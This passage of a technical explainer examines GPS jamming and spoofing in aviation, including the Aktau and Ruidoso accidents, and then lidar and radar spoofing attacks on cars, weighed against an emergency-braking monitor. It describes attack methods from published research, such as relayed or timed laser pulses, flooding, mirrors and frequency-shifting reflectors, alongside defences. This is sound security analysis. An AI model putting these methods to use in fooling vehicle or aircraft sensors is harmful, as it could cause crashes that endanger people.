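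The guide also warns that the effects of spoofing may start late and continue after it stops. A crew could therefore fly through a spoofed region at cruising height, where a false warning does little harm, and still have an unreliable terrain system when descending to land hours later.

A crew can weigh a warning against other evidence, but the automatic system on the F-16 flies the recovery itself. On an airliner, a false position would make such a system climb unnecessarily, perhaps towards other traffic.

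### How many flights meet interference

Many published figures mix jamming and spoofing, and they count different things. SkAI Data Services, which runs the tracking site GPSWise, counts flights. Such trackers use the radio messages in which aircraft broadcast their position and how accurate and trustworthy it is. A drop in the reported quality suggests jamming, and an impossible jump in position suggests spoofing. The counts cover only aircraft whose messages somebody receives.

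Authorities instead count reports from crews. The RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an *Aviation Week* article, gives EASA's figure. AFP's *Sharp rise in GPS jamming in aviation over Baltic Sea* (2025) gives Swedish data, FTN News' *German Flights Disrupted by GPS Spoofing Surge in 2025* (2025) gives German data, and Hunt gives Finnish data. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ gives a figure for the Gulf.

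| Where | Period | Count | Jamming or spoofing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2024 | over 310,000 flights | Spoofing only | SkAI Data Services |
| Worldwide | around May 2024 | 1,000 to 1,500 flights a day | Spoofing only | SkAI Data Services |
| Worldwide | April 2026 | about 900 flights a day | Not separated | SkAI's founder, in Hunt |
| Europe (EASA) | 2025 | about 6,000 reports | Spoofing only | RNT Foundation |
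| Sweden | all of 2023 | 55 incidents | Not separated | AFP |
| Sweden | 2025, to 18 August | 733 incidents | Not separated | AFP |
| Germany | January to August 2025 | 447 incidents, against 25 two years earlier | Not separated | FTN News |
| Finland | all of 2025 | 1,704 reports | Not separated | Hunt |
| Finland | January and February 2026 | 421 reports | Not separated | Hunt |
| Gulf | by March 2026 | over 700 flights | Suspected spoofing | RTÉ |

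A change in reporting habits can't easily explain the steep rise in incidents around the Baltic. Sweden went from about one incident a week to about three a day, and its Transport Agency traces the interference to Russian territory. But the Swedish, German and Finnish numbers do not show how many crews lost their position and how many received a false one. The headline of the German article calls the incidents spoofing, while the text refers only to disruptions.

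The worldwide figure of about 900 flights a day in 2026 includes jamming, while SkAI's figure for 2024, 310,000 flights or roughly 850 a day, covers only spoofing, so comparing them does not show whether spoofing has increased. Subtracting SkAI's figure from the 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents that RTÉ reports for 2024 would not give the amount of jamming, because SkAI counts flights and RTÉ counts incidents.

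Crew reports almost certainly understate the problem. The RNT Foundation relays an estimate that spoofing is 50 times more frequent than reported. Multiplying EASA's figure by 50 gives 300,000 cases in 2025, or about 820 a day. This is similar to SkAI's average for 2024, although the two cover different areas. Crews may also report less as interference becomes routine. In *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, the US pilots' association AOPA searched a database of flight crews' safety reports and found about 50 on GPS interference, including jamming, in 2024 and 40 in 2025, compared with only about half a dozen a year up to 2023.

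In EASA's data, 25% of spoofing incidents occurred on approach. This is the most worrying figure in these sources for terrain warnings, because approach is when high ground is closest and the crew has the least time to decide whether a warning is genuine.

### Two accidents during interference

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan published a preliminary report in February 2025. As Hunt summarises it, the crew met electronic interference and lost GPS near Grozny, where fog made it difficult to land using ground beacons. After two failed attempts the pilots turned back towards Baku, and the aircraft lost its primary controls on the way.

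Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft beforehand. Orda.kz's *AZAL Plane Crash* reports that at 05:13 UTC the flight recorder showed normal engines and hydraulics, and problems only with the two GPS receivers. Losing both is consistent with jamming, though spoofing can also make a receiver lose its position. Kun.uz's *Azerbaijan responds to Kazakhstan’s report on the AZAL plane crash* (2025) reports that Azerbaijan's transport ministry saw no evidence of a bird strike or an oxygen cylinder explosion. Hunt notes that in October 2025 President Putin said Russian air defence missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone had been responsible.

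The crash is therefore a poor example of a terrain warning failure. Hunt mentions "pull up" warnings near Grozny, but the warnings Orda.kz gives exact times for came in the last nine minutes, when the damaged aircraft was close to the ground near Aktau. Nothing suggests that these were false. SkAI's founder and the head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation both told Hunt that without the interference the aircraft would very probably have landed at Grozny. Their judgement is plausible, but they are outside experts. The investigation was still open on 1 May 2026, according to Report.az's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026), and the final report will set out the causes.

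The King Air accident involved jamming by the US military. Shortly before midnight on 13 May 2026, the Beechcraft air ambulance left Roswell, New Mexico, to collect a patient near Ruidoso. The flight briefing included a notice of the jamming. At 00:00 the controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS and needed a heading. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one had trouble identifying a ground beacon the controller had directed it to.

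According to the NTSB, air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming at about 00:05, and by 00:07 the aircraft's position broadcasts were arriving at their normal rate again. A minute later, the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso and could continue visually, and the controller cleared them to do so. At about 00:10 air traffic control told the military it could resume jamming. The night was clear but moonless, and the Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, lay between the aircraft and the airport. At 00:15 the aircraft hit them at about 9,950 feet. All four people on board died.

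The NTSB's preliminary report assigns no cause. The investigators have established only that the jamming took place, that the crew reported losing GPS, and that they later chose a visual approach. Other organisations have gone further. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) claims the NTSB confirms that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation capability, and AOPA calls GPS interference a factor in the accident. An expert interviewed by AP asked why a crew that could see the runway would fly into a mountain. Jamming was also not the crew's only difficulty. The airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of service, and without a local altimeter setting neither of its two instrument approaches was authorised, including the one that does not need GPS.

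The jamming did not affect every receiver equally. A separate tracking device on board recorded GPS positions for the whole flight, including the period when the crew had none. The preliminary report does not mention a terrain warning system. If the aircraft had one that depended on the crew's GPS receiver, the jamming that resumed five minutes before the impact could have disabled its forward-looking function.

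## Lidar: false points, erased points and relayed pulses

A lidar emits its own light rather than relying on faint signals from space, so a transmitter hundreds of kilometres away cannot disturb it. But like a satellite receiver, it calculates distance from a signal's travel time, so an attacker who can change the measured time can change the distance.

### How outside light changes a distance

A lidar calculates distance as d = cΔt/2, where Δt is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo, c is the speed of light, and the division by 2 accounts for the light's trip out and back. An extra delay of 100 billionths of a second (100 ns) therefore adds 15 m to the reported distance. For the car at 60 km/h, this delay makes an obstacle at the monitor's braking distance of 28.2 m appear to be 43 m away, so the monitor does not trigger.

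An ordinary surface scatters a laser pulse in all directions, so only a tiny part of the light returns to the lidar. An attacker's pulse arrives directly and can easily be stronger than this echo. When it is, the lidar times the attacker's pulse instead. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, point out that this changes only the measured distance, so an attacker can move a point along its beam but not sideways.

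An attacker can create a false object by sliding points towards the car, or hide a real obstacle by sliding its points away from their true place. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that false points can also mislead software that locates a vehicle by matching lidar scans, but the braking monitor does not need the vehicle's position.

### Why a relay cannot place an object nearer than the attacker

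The first published lidar spoofing attack, in 2015, relayed the lidar's own pulses back to it, producing at least 200 false points.

Suppose an attacker at distance D from the lidar relays its pulses. Each pulse takes D/c to reach the attacker and D/c to return. If the relay adds a delay τ, the lidar records a time of 2D/c + τ and reports a distance of D + cτ/2. The relay cannot send a pulse back before receiving it, so τ cannot be negative and the false point appears at the attacker's distance or further away. An attacker 20 m away whose relay takes 100 ns creates a false point at 35 m.

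The false point also appears in the attacker's direction, because the narrow beam of a scanning lidar reaches the attacker only when it points there. On a straight road, a line from the car through an attacker on the verge leads away from the lane, so the false points appear off the road. On a bend, the line may cross the lane further ahead, and the monitor could brake for false points there.

Flash lidars are more exposed because they light up a wide area at once instead of scanning it. Sato and colleagues relayed the light of one such lidar and moved an entire row of its measurements far beyond the real surfaces. A monitor that relied on that row would overestimate distances and could fail to intervene when there is a real obstacle.

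To place a false object nearer than themselves, attackers must send their pulse before the lidar's pulse reaches them, so they have to predict when the lidar will fire. They can do this with older lidars, which fire on a fixed schedule. Researchers could create about 10 false points this way in 2017 and about 200 by 2020, and Sato and colleagues have since created more than 6,000 with better optics and timing. A car directly ahead produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker could now imitate a complete car. Earlier attacks had too few points for that and relied on small patterns that a neural network would mistake for a car.

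### Two ways to hide an obstacle

Most lidars discard readings below a minimum distance, often between 0.1 m and 1 m, because the pulses return too quickly to time accurately. An attacker who can predict the firing times can move all of an obstacle's points below that minimum, so that the lidar discards them. One of the lidars that Sato and colleagues tested measures down to 0 m and would keep the points. A monitor using that lidar would detect an obstacle at zero distance and brake, unless its software discards such points as reflections from the car's own body.

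The other method needs no prediction. The attacker floods the lidar with pulses at a higher rate than the lidar fires its own, so a false pulse falls within every measurement. Each affected beam then gives a random distance. In the model of Sato and colleagues, these distances spread evenly between zero and a maximum that depends on the gap between the attacker's pulses. Flooding is partly spoofing and partly jamming, since the lidar records each pulse as an echo but the scan is mostly noise. An earlier attack used a continuous beam instead of pulses to hide a metal plate of about 40 by 40 cm, but it lasted less than four seconds because a strong continuous beam is difficult to sustain.

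### Randomised firing times and pulse fingerprints

Many recent lidars have one of two features that make these attacks harder. Manufacturers designed both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, not to resist deliberate attackers.

Some lidars can shift each pulse's firing time by a random amount. An attacker can then no longer predict the next firing, so false points appear at distances the attacker did not choose. Sato and colleagues found that this scattered the false points with a standard deviation of 1.5 m for one lidar, 26 m for another and 110 m for a third. Randomisation prevents an attacker from drawing a chosen shape or moving points reliably below the minimum range. It does not prevent flooding, which needs no timing. In principle it does not prevent a relay either, because a relay responds to each pulse as it arrives.

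A lidar with pulse fingerprinting sends a recognisable pattern and rejects returns that do not match it. In the lidar that Sato and colleagues examined, the pattern appears to be a pair of pulses with a varying gap between them. A flood of pulses matches the gap only occasionally, by chance. A relay that repeats the pair exactly should still pass, because the pulses are genuine and only their travel time is false.

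The comparison covered nine lidars, three first-generation and six newer. The table lists five that show the main differences. Its last column gives the share of points that a flood removed within the angle it reached.

| Lidar | Year | Feature | Could an attacker draw a chosen shape? | Points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 2016 | None | Yes | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 2017 | None, but fires two pulses at once | No, points move in pairs | 72% |
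| Livox Horizon | 2020 | Randomised firing | No | 80% |
| Robosense Helios | 2021 | Randomised firing | No | 25% |
| Hesai XT32 | 2020 | Fingerprinting | No | 2% |

The figure for the Helios is misleadingly low because the attack reached only the middle of its unusually tall field of view. There, it removed about as many points as on the other lidars without fingerprinting. A sixth lidar lost almost no points because it uses a rare wavelength, and the team could not obtain a strong enough laser at that wavelength. That protection would disappear if such lasers became common.

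Sato and colleagues then used their measurements to simulate attacks on neural networks that detect cars in lidar scans. Without randomisation, five network designs detected a false car in 80 to 100% of cases. Randomisation reduced the average to between 16 and 34%. But two networks trained on other data still detected the false car in 90% and 100% of cases, because they had learned to recognise a car from very few points.

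Fingerprinting helped little against false objects, since the roughly 100 points that got past it were usually enough for a network to detect a car. It worked much better against the removal of real points. In simulated drives towards a parked car at 40 km/h, flooding that began 18 m or more before the car caused a crash in every run with the three lidars that had no fingerprinting. With the fingerprinting lidar, none of the 70 attacked runs ended in a crash.

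The two features differ in value for a monitor that reads raw points. Suppose an attacker aims a false wall at 20 m and randomisation scatters its points with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. A neural network may no longer recognise a wall, but practically every point is still within 28.2 m, so the monitor brakes. Larger scatter also leaves some points within that distance. A fingerprint that lets through 2% of the false points keeps most of the genuine ones, which protects against missed interventions. But if the monitor acts on a few near points, that 2% could be enough to force an intervention.

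### Why eye safety keeps the fingerprint simple

A pair of pulses contains only one secret, the gap between them. A pattern of ten pulses would be much harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits how much laser power a lidar may emit in a given time. If it sends N pulses per measurement instead of one, each can have only 1/N of the power.

Sato and colleagues estimate that this reduces the lidar's range by a factor of √N. The strength of an echo falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a pulse with a quarter of the power gives an equally strong echo at half the distance. A lidar that detects an obstacle at 120 m with one pulse would detect it at 60 m with four and at 30 m with sixteen. At 60 km/h, the car could barely stop within 30 m. At 120 km/h, it needs 96 m to stop, and even two pulses would cut the range to about 85 m.

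Designers could look for patterns that encode more information in fewer pulses, or use a wavelength that the eye tolerates better, which would allow more power. Randomised firing does not have this drawback, because it changes only when the lidar fires.

### A roadside attack on a moving car

In earlier experiments on real lidars, the lidar was stationary or moved at walking pace. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, in which they attacked a car driving at up to 60 km/h. Aiming is the main difficulty, because a one-degree error misses by 1.7 m at 100 m. The team therefore built a device that tracks a moving lidar automatically.

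The test took place on a flat, straight private road. A pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane, and the device stood at the roadside 10 m further on. A person drove the car towards them, and the attack began when the car was about 110 m from the device. The team repeated the drive four times at each of six speeds and measured the results over the last 70 m before the pedestrian.

In one set of drives, the car used a lidar with randomised firing and the manufacturer's own neural network to look for the pedestrian. In another, the lidar had fingerprinting and the network came from Apollo, an open-source driving system. For the fingerprinting lidar, the team used a much denser flood, which matches the gap between the two pulses more often. But a laser that fires faster heats up and weakens, so the denser flood can cover only part of the lidar's view. In tests with a stationary lidar, it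 removed at least 96% of the points in a 20-degree window, but for one lidar only 38% in a 60-degree window.

The table gives the share of scans in which the network missed the pedestrian. The figures under attack are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised lidar, no attack | Randomised lidar, attack | Fingerprinting lidar, no attack | Fingerprinting lidar, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
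| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the randomised lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans until the car was 20 m away. The team chose 20 m because it is the braking distance at 60 km/h. They note in their slides that this excludes the distance a car travels before the brakes take effect. With the half-second delay assumed for the braking monitor, a car at 60 km/h that first detects the pedestrian at 20 m cannot stop in time.

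For the fingerprinting lidar, the network missed the pedestrian in half the scans between 20 and 30 m with or without an attack, so the 50% in the table does not show that the attack had any effect at this distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the fall from 100% to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's light, which it needs for the denser flood. The effect is clear beyond 50 m, where the network always detected the pedestrian without an attack.

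A person drove the car in these tests, so it did not react to the lidar. For a closed-loop test, in which the software's reactions steer the car, the team used a small development vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle had the older VLP-32c lidar and detected obstacles with Euclidean clustering, which groups nearby points and treats each group as an object. This method uses no neural network, so the lidar and its software formed a simple sensor.

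Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under flooding, it drove into the mock car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the team used the older lidar's fixed firing schedule to create a false wall. The vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there while the attack lasted.

These results are the most relevant to a runtime monitor because they show both kinds of error in a system without learned perception. But the paper describes no emergency brake that was independent of Autoware.ai, so the crash does not show whether a separate monitor would have stopped the vehicle. The low speed also limits the comparison, because at 5 km/h the braking monitor would trigger only 0.8 m from the obstacle. Sato and colleagues kept the speed low to avoid damage. They believe the attack would also work on a fast car under software control,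 but they did not test this.

The parts and laboratory instruments cost about $12,000, and the researchers consider the engineering effort high. Before publication, the team informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop self-driving cars. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

### Mirrors and electromagnetic interference

An attacker can change a lidar reading with mirrors, without emitting any light. In *Seeing is Deceiving* by Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), mirrors that cost about $60 caused false emergency braking in a vehicle running Autoware. A mirror can create false points that appear behind it, and it can also erase real points by deflecting the pulse towards the sky, so that no echo returns.

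To hide an obstacle, the mirror has to stand between it and the lidar. The mirror can create a false obstacle in the car's path only if the line from the lidar through the mirror leads into that path. This is difficult on a straight road for the same reason as with a relay. Yahia and colleagues describe a car turning at a junction, where a mirror on the corner reflects pulses onto the car's own side, so that an object appears where the car is about to go.

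Neither randomised firing nor fingerprinting helps here, because the light comes from the lidar itself and has the right pattern.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) studies electromagnetic interference, which acts on the lidar's electronics instead of its optics. A lidar converts each echo into a small electrical pulse before timing it, and its internal wires can pick up radio waves. Interference could therefore add a false pulse or hide a real one. Optical filters cannot block it, but metal shielding can weaken it.

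### What the braking monitor would receive

The braking monitor checks whether any raw point shows an obstacle within 28.2 m. The same attack can have opposite effects on this monitor and on a neural network.

| Attack | Effect on the points | Result for the monitor | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False wall at 20 m | Many points at 20 m | Forced intervention | Autoware.ai vehicle stopped from 15 km/h |
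| Obstacle's points moved below minimum range | Lidar deletes them | Missed intervention if no echo counts as a clear road | Simulated drives at 40 km/h |
| Obstacle's points moved beyond 28.2 m | Only long distances | Missed intervention | Relay on a stationary flash lidar |
| Flooding | Random distances, some short | Depends on how many near points the monitor requires | Autoware.ai vehicle hit a mock car at 5 km/h |

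Suppose flooding spreads false distances evenly between 0 and 150 m, and an obstacle 40 m away would normally produce 100 points. About 19 of the false points would then be closer than 28.2 m, and the probability of having none that close is about one in a billion. A monitor that brakes for any point that close would brake too early, which is a forced intervention. If the obstacle would normally produce only 10 points, the probability of having no false point that close would be 12% in a single scan, and the next scan could still produce one.

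The Autoware.ai vehicle did not brake, probably because its software looks for groups of neighbouring points and the false points were too scattered to form one. A monitor could fail for the same reason if its designer resolved Chow and colleagues' snow dilemma by making it ignore isolated near points. A flood would then remove the obstacle's real points, and the monitor would ignore the near points that the flood creates.

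The removal rates from the road test are not enough to tell which of these would happen. At 60 km/h, the flood removed 97% of the pedestrian's points between 20 and 30 m, but this figure includes only points missing from the pedestrian's outline, not how many reappeared nearer to the car, which is what matters for the monitor. The remaining 3% might also be enough to trigger a monitor that brakes for two or three points, even though the neural network needed more.

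If the monitor missed obstacles as often as the network did, an attacker would have a good chance of causing a serious crash. Suppose the pedestrian is standing in the lane and the lidar scans ten times a second. The car makes about five scans between 28 m and 20 m, each with a 96% chance of missing the pedestrian. If misses were independent, all five scans would miss 82% of the time, and the car would then hit the pedestrian at 39 km/h or more. The chance of missing the pedestrian in all twelve scans until braking could no longer reduce the impact would be about 26%. That last figure is probably too low, because misses tend to come in runs. None of these experiments measured such a sequence with a raw-point monitor.

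### What a monitor should do about missing echoes

A lidar often receives no echo for harmless reasons. A beam aimed above the horizon travels into the sky, and a dark, distant object may reflect too little light to detect. A monitor can't brake for every missing echo, because the car would never move, but if it ignores them all it will miss an erased obstacle.

The direction of the beam helps distinguish the two cases. Suppose the lidar is 2 m above a flat road. A beam that points 5 degrees downwards hits the road after about 23 m, unless it hits something else first. If the lidar receives no echo, something is wrong, although the cause may be a puddle. If it reports a distance of 80 m, the point would lie 5 m below the road, which is impossible. The monitor can therefore treat the road as clear only as far as the lidar receives echoes from the road surface at the expected distances. An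 erased obstacle would leave a gap in these echoes.

The monitor could then limit the car's speed to match. If it could confirm only 15 m of clear road, the car with the half-second delay could drive at no more than 41 km/h. If the echoes stopped suddenly, the car would not need to brake at once. If the last good scan had confirmed 60 m of clear road, the same car at 60 km/h could travel another 32 m, or 1.9 seconds, before it had to brake to stop within those 60 m. That would avoid an emergency stop after a single bad scan, but it only protects against stationary obstacles, since a pedestrian could step into the road in the meantime.

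Under this rule, many attacks that would have made the monitor miss an intervention force one instead. An attacker who floods the lidar can no longer easily hide an obstacle, but can make the car slow down or stop. That seems the better outcome on a city street, though less so on a motorway with traffic behind. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues recommend that manufacturers check whether the lidar is still delivering usable data, and suggest slowing down when it is not, as human drivers do when they cannot see well. They say that how best to recover is an open problem because it depends on the situation. They also expect the random pattern of a flood to be easy to recognise. Their journal article *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers detection as well as attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes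 reconstructing the jammed scan with a neural network, but the monitor would then have to trust a learned component again.

The road-echo rule would also slow the car in rain when there is no attack, because a wet road can act like a mirror and reflect the pulses away from the lidar. Hills and dips change the expected distances, so the designer has to set a tolerance wide enough to allow for them but narrow enough that an obstacle isn't mistaken for road.

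An attacker could also try to forge the road echoes. This may be possible on a lidar with a fixed firing schedule, since Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could place points with an error of about 10 cm within a scan. Randomised firing makes it much harder. Even with the weakest randomisation they measured, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 m, a forged echo on the 5-degree beam would typically lie about 13 cm above or below the road. More than a fifth of the forged points would be over 10 cm above the road, the smallest obstacle height in the example from Bansal and colleagues, so the monitor would treat them as obstacles. The forgery would therefore probably stop the car instead of hiding anything.

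A mirror could defeat the rule without any such precision. Suppose an upright mirror stands in front of an obstacle and reflects an empty stretch of flat road at the side. A beam that points 5 degrees downwards keeps that angle after reflection, so it still hits the road after a total of 23 m. The lidar therefore measures the same distances as on an empty road ahead, without the gap that would have revealed the obstacle. Yahia and colleagues describe a removal attack of this kind, in which the redirected pulses return measurements of clear ground. The edges or stand of a real mirror might return echoes, but nobody in these experiments tested whether a raw-point monitor would detect them.

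## Radar and radio ranging: interference and false targets

Rain and snow affect car radar much less than lidar, because radio waves pass through them more easily than laser light does. However, a radar processes any signal that resembles an echo of its own transmission, whatever the source.

### How a frequency sweep gives distance and speed

Most car radars transmit continuously instead of sending short pulses. The frequency rises steadily for some tens of microseconds, drops back and rises again. Engineers call each rise a sweep, and the method frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW) radar. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has reached a higher frequency. The radar subtracts one frequency from the other and calculates the distance:

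d = cf/2S

Here f is the frequency difference, S is the rate at which the frequency rises, and c is the speed of light. Suppose the frequency rises by 10 MHz per microsecond for 30 microseconds. An echo from an obstacle 28.2 m away, the distance at which the braking monitor triggers, returns after 0.188 microseconds, so the difference is 1.88 MHz. An obstacle at 43 m gives a difference of 2.87 MHz.

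The radar measures speed by comparing successive sweeps. In 30 microseconds, a car at 60 km/h gets half a millimetre closer to a stationary obstacle, which shortens the echo's path by 1 mm. This is about a quarter of the wavelength, a shift the radar can measure. It usually combines a hundred or more sweeps. A real echo appears at nearly the same distance in every sweep, so it adds up, while noise mostly does not.

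The subtraction also works on a signal from another transmitter. If that transmitter copies the sweep with a suitable delay, the radar calculates a distance to an obstacle that does not exist. As with a lidar, extra delay moves the false target further away, and a transmitter that can predict the next sweep can make the target appear closer to the radar than the transmitter is.

The attacker needs little power. The radar's waves spread out on the way to the obstacle and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so doubling the distance makes the echo of a small obstacle 16 times weaker. Doubling the distance makes a direct signal from another transmitter only four times weaker.

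### Interference between ordinary radars

The same advantage lets the radars of oncoming cars interfere with each other by accident. Suppose the other car's radar sweeps down in frequency as fast as the receiver's sweeps up, and the receiver ignores frequency differences above 10 MHz, which correspond to obstacles beyond 150 m. The other radar's signal then gets through only while the two frequencies cross, for about 1 microsecond in each 30-microsecond sweep. That burst contains many frequencies, so it raises the noise at every distance and can hide weak echoes.

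Two identical radars produce a false target only if their sweeps start within about a microsecond of each other, which has roughly a one in 30 chance of happening if their timing is unrelated. Even then, if their clocks differ by one part in 100,000, the false target appears to move at 1,500 m/s, so software can easily discard it.

A deliberate spoofer has to remove these mismatches. In *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023), Graff and Humphreys used simulations to study how a spoofer could do this by listening to the target radar. The spoofer must estimate the sweep very accurately and keep correcting for clock errors and the movement of both vehicles, which they call difficult, especially with off-the-shelf radar equipment.

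### False targets on the road

In 2016, Chen Yan and colleagues jammed the radar of a parked Tesla Model S, and the vehicle in front of it disappeared from the dashboard display. Later researchers tried to control what the radar measured.

Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, falsified distance and speed at the same time with a single transmitter. A designer can check one against the other, since an obstacle approaching at 10 m/s must be 10 m nearer a second later. Their false vehicles were consistent in this way, and could lead a car to make an emergency stop or accelerate for no reason. However, the attack signal reached the radar through cables, according to *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022). That paper claims the first fully wireless attack on automotive-grade radars in the band they use on the road. The attack created several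 moving objects in chosen directions and used noise to remove real ones.

Some early attacks also required prior knowledge of the radar. *Who is in Control?* (2020) assumes that attackers know the radar's type and therefore its sweep, though they need no access to the car or knowledge of its perception software. According to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), the 2024 system MadRadar estimates an unknown radar's sweep in real time from the outside, and can then add false objects and remove or shift real ones. Keeping the sweep secret is therefore a weak defence if the radar repeats it.

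Reflectors avoid the timing problem. The survey describes mmSpoof, a reflector that shifts the frequency of the radar's own signal and sends it back. It worked on commercial car radars in moving traffic scenes at over 100 m. If the reflector raises the frequency, the difference f shrinks and the false target appears nearer than the reflector. A lidar relay can only add delay, so it cannot make a target appear nearer than the relay.

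Passive objects can also spoof radar, and they need no electronics. Zhang and colleagues list tags made of metamaterials, whose fine structure controls how they reflect radio waves. These tags can create false objects or hide real ones. A passive tag reflects the sensor's own signal, as a mirror does in front of a lidar, so there is no foreign transmission to detect. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026), which belongs to the same line of work, cites attacks from 2025 and 2026 on radars that detect intruders or measure chest movement. Researchers have therefore applied the method well beyond roads.

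### What this means for emergency braking

A braking monitor that uses only radar treats a steady false target at 20 m, approaching at the car's own speed, as an obstacle and intervenes. Many newer cars also require a camera to confirm the obstacle before they brake hard, which makes this attack more difficult. But a monitor that waits for camera confirmation usually depends on learned perception again.

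A false speed, like a false distance, can make a monitor miss an intervention. Suppose the monitor allows for the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. If a stationary car appears to be moving at 60 km/h in the same direction, the monitor subtracts a braking distance of 19.8 m for that car and waits until the gap is only 8.3 m. The monitored vehicle then hits the car at the full 60 km/h. Checking the reported speed against the change in distance would expose this false speed, because the gap would shrink by 16.7 m each second while the reported closing speed was zero. It would not expose an attack like Komissarov and Wool's, in which the reported speed and distance are consistent.

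The attacker can also hide the obstacle in noise. Zhang and colleagues note that this requires a strong signal and that distance limits it. A truck returns a much stronger echo than a pedestrian, so more noise is needed to hide it. If a radar normally detects a pedestrian at 80 m, noise 16 times stronger halves this distance, and noise about 65 times stronger reduces it to 28.2 m, where the car at 60 km/h has to brake.

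The road-echo rule for lidar does not work for radar, because a flat road reflects most radio waves forwards, away from the car, and a radar receives little from an empty road even without an attack. But a radar can measure its own noise level, and a monitor could lower the permitted speed as the noise rises. If the noise were 256 times normal, the pedestrian would be detectable only within 20 m and the car could drive at no more than 49 km/h. Under this rule, jamming would slow the car, which is a mild forced intervention, but the rule would not stop a clean false target that adds no noise.

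### Varying the sweep and listening for other transmitters

A radar can start each sweep after a small random delay. If the spoofer mispredicts the start time by 1 microsecond, the false target moves by 150 m. The false signals no longer add up over many sweeps, so they turn into noise. The radar can also vary how fast its frequency rises during a sweep, or jump between frequency bands. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* names a frequency-hopping design called BlueFMCW as a countermeasure to both interference and spoofing.

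A sensor can also stop transmitting at random moments and listen. Any signal it receives during the pause comes from another source. This is a simple form of challenge and response, in which a sensor varies its signal unpredictably and checks whether the reply changes to match.

The table shows what each measure can achieve in principle. The entries follow from the distance formula, not from testing all the combinations.

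| Source of the signal | Random start times | Random sweep rates | Listening pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car's radar | No lasting false target | No lasting false target | Detect it |
| Spoofer that predicts the sweep | False target scattered | False target scattered | Detect it if it keeps transmitting |
| Reflector that shifts the frequency | No effect | False target scattered | No effect |
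| Passive tag | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A reflector returns whatever the radar has just sent, so a random start time does not affect it, but a random sweep rate does because the same frequency shift then corresponds to a different distance in each sweep. If the rate varies by 10% either way, a target that the attacker moved by 20 m would scatter by about 2 m. That could weaken it below the detection threshold, but a strong reflection might still register several times within the braking distance. Varying the rate also complicates speed measurement, because the radar measures speed by comparing sweeps and has to correct for their differences first.

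The evidence for these measures is more limited than for lidar, where Sato and colleagues compared commercial sensors with and without randomisation. Graff and Humphreys show why an accurate copy is hard to make, but only in simulation, and MadRadar shows that a spoofer can estimate an unknown sweep. A radar would therefore have to change its sweep faster than a spoofer could follow, and changing it once an hour would help little.

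### Radio altimeters and 5G

The older part of terrain warning systems relies on the radio altimeter, a downward-facing radar similar to a car's. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) lists automatic landing, terrain warnings and collision avoidance among the systems that use the altimeter's height readings. A false height could make an aircraft manoeuvre unexpectedly just before touchdown or stop a ground warning from working, and the pilot might not notice in time.

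Radar altimeters use the band from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. Nearby frequencies used to carry weak satellite signals, but in 2020 the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to mobile networks, whose base stations transmit far stronger signals. The aviation industry warned that altimeters could fail near airports. Wireless companies delayed full-power operation around airports for more than a year, airlines had to refit many altimeters, and 21 licence holders voluntarily agreed to limit their signals until 1 January 2028.

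A July 2025 law orders an auction of more frequencies, and the FCC has made the band from 3.98 to 4.14 GHz available to mobile networks. This shrinks the frequency gap between mobile networks and altimeters from 220 MHz to 60 MHz. FlightGlobal reports that even altimeters that meet the 2023 requirements cannot tolerate signals from the new band.

The FAA issued its final rule in July 2026. Large airliners must have altimeters that withstand the new signals by 30 December 2030, one day before the FCC allows the new networks to start. Almost all other aircraft with radio altimeters in the contiguous United States have until 31 October 2034. The FAA estimates the cost at $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion. The companies that win the auction will cover most of it through rebates for US operators, while foreign airlines must pay their own costs.

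The FAA says the altimeters in service today could not withstand the change when the voluntary limits end or when the new transmitters start operating. One member of the public objected that no systematic interference had occurred and that the existing limits were enough. That may be true of the past, but the FAA's case is about these future changes.

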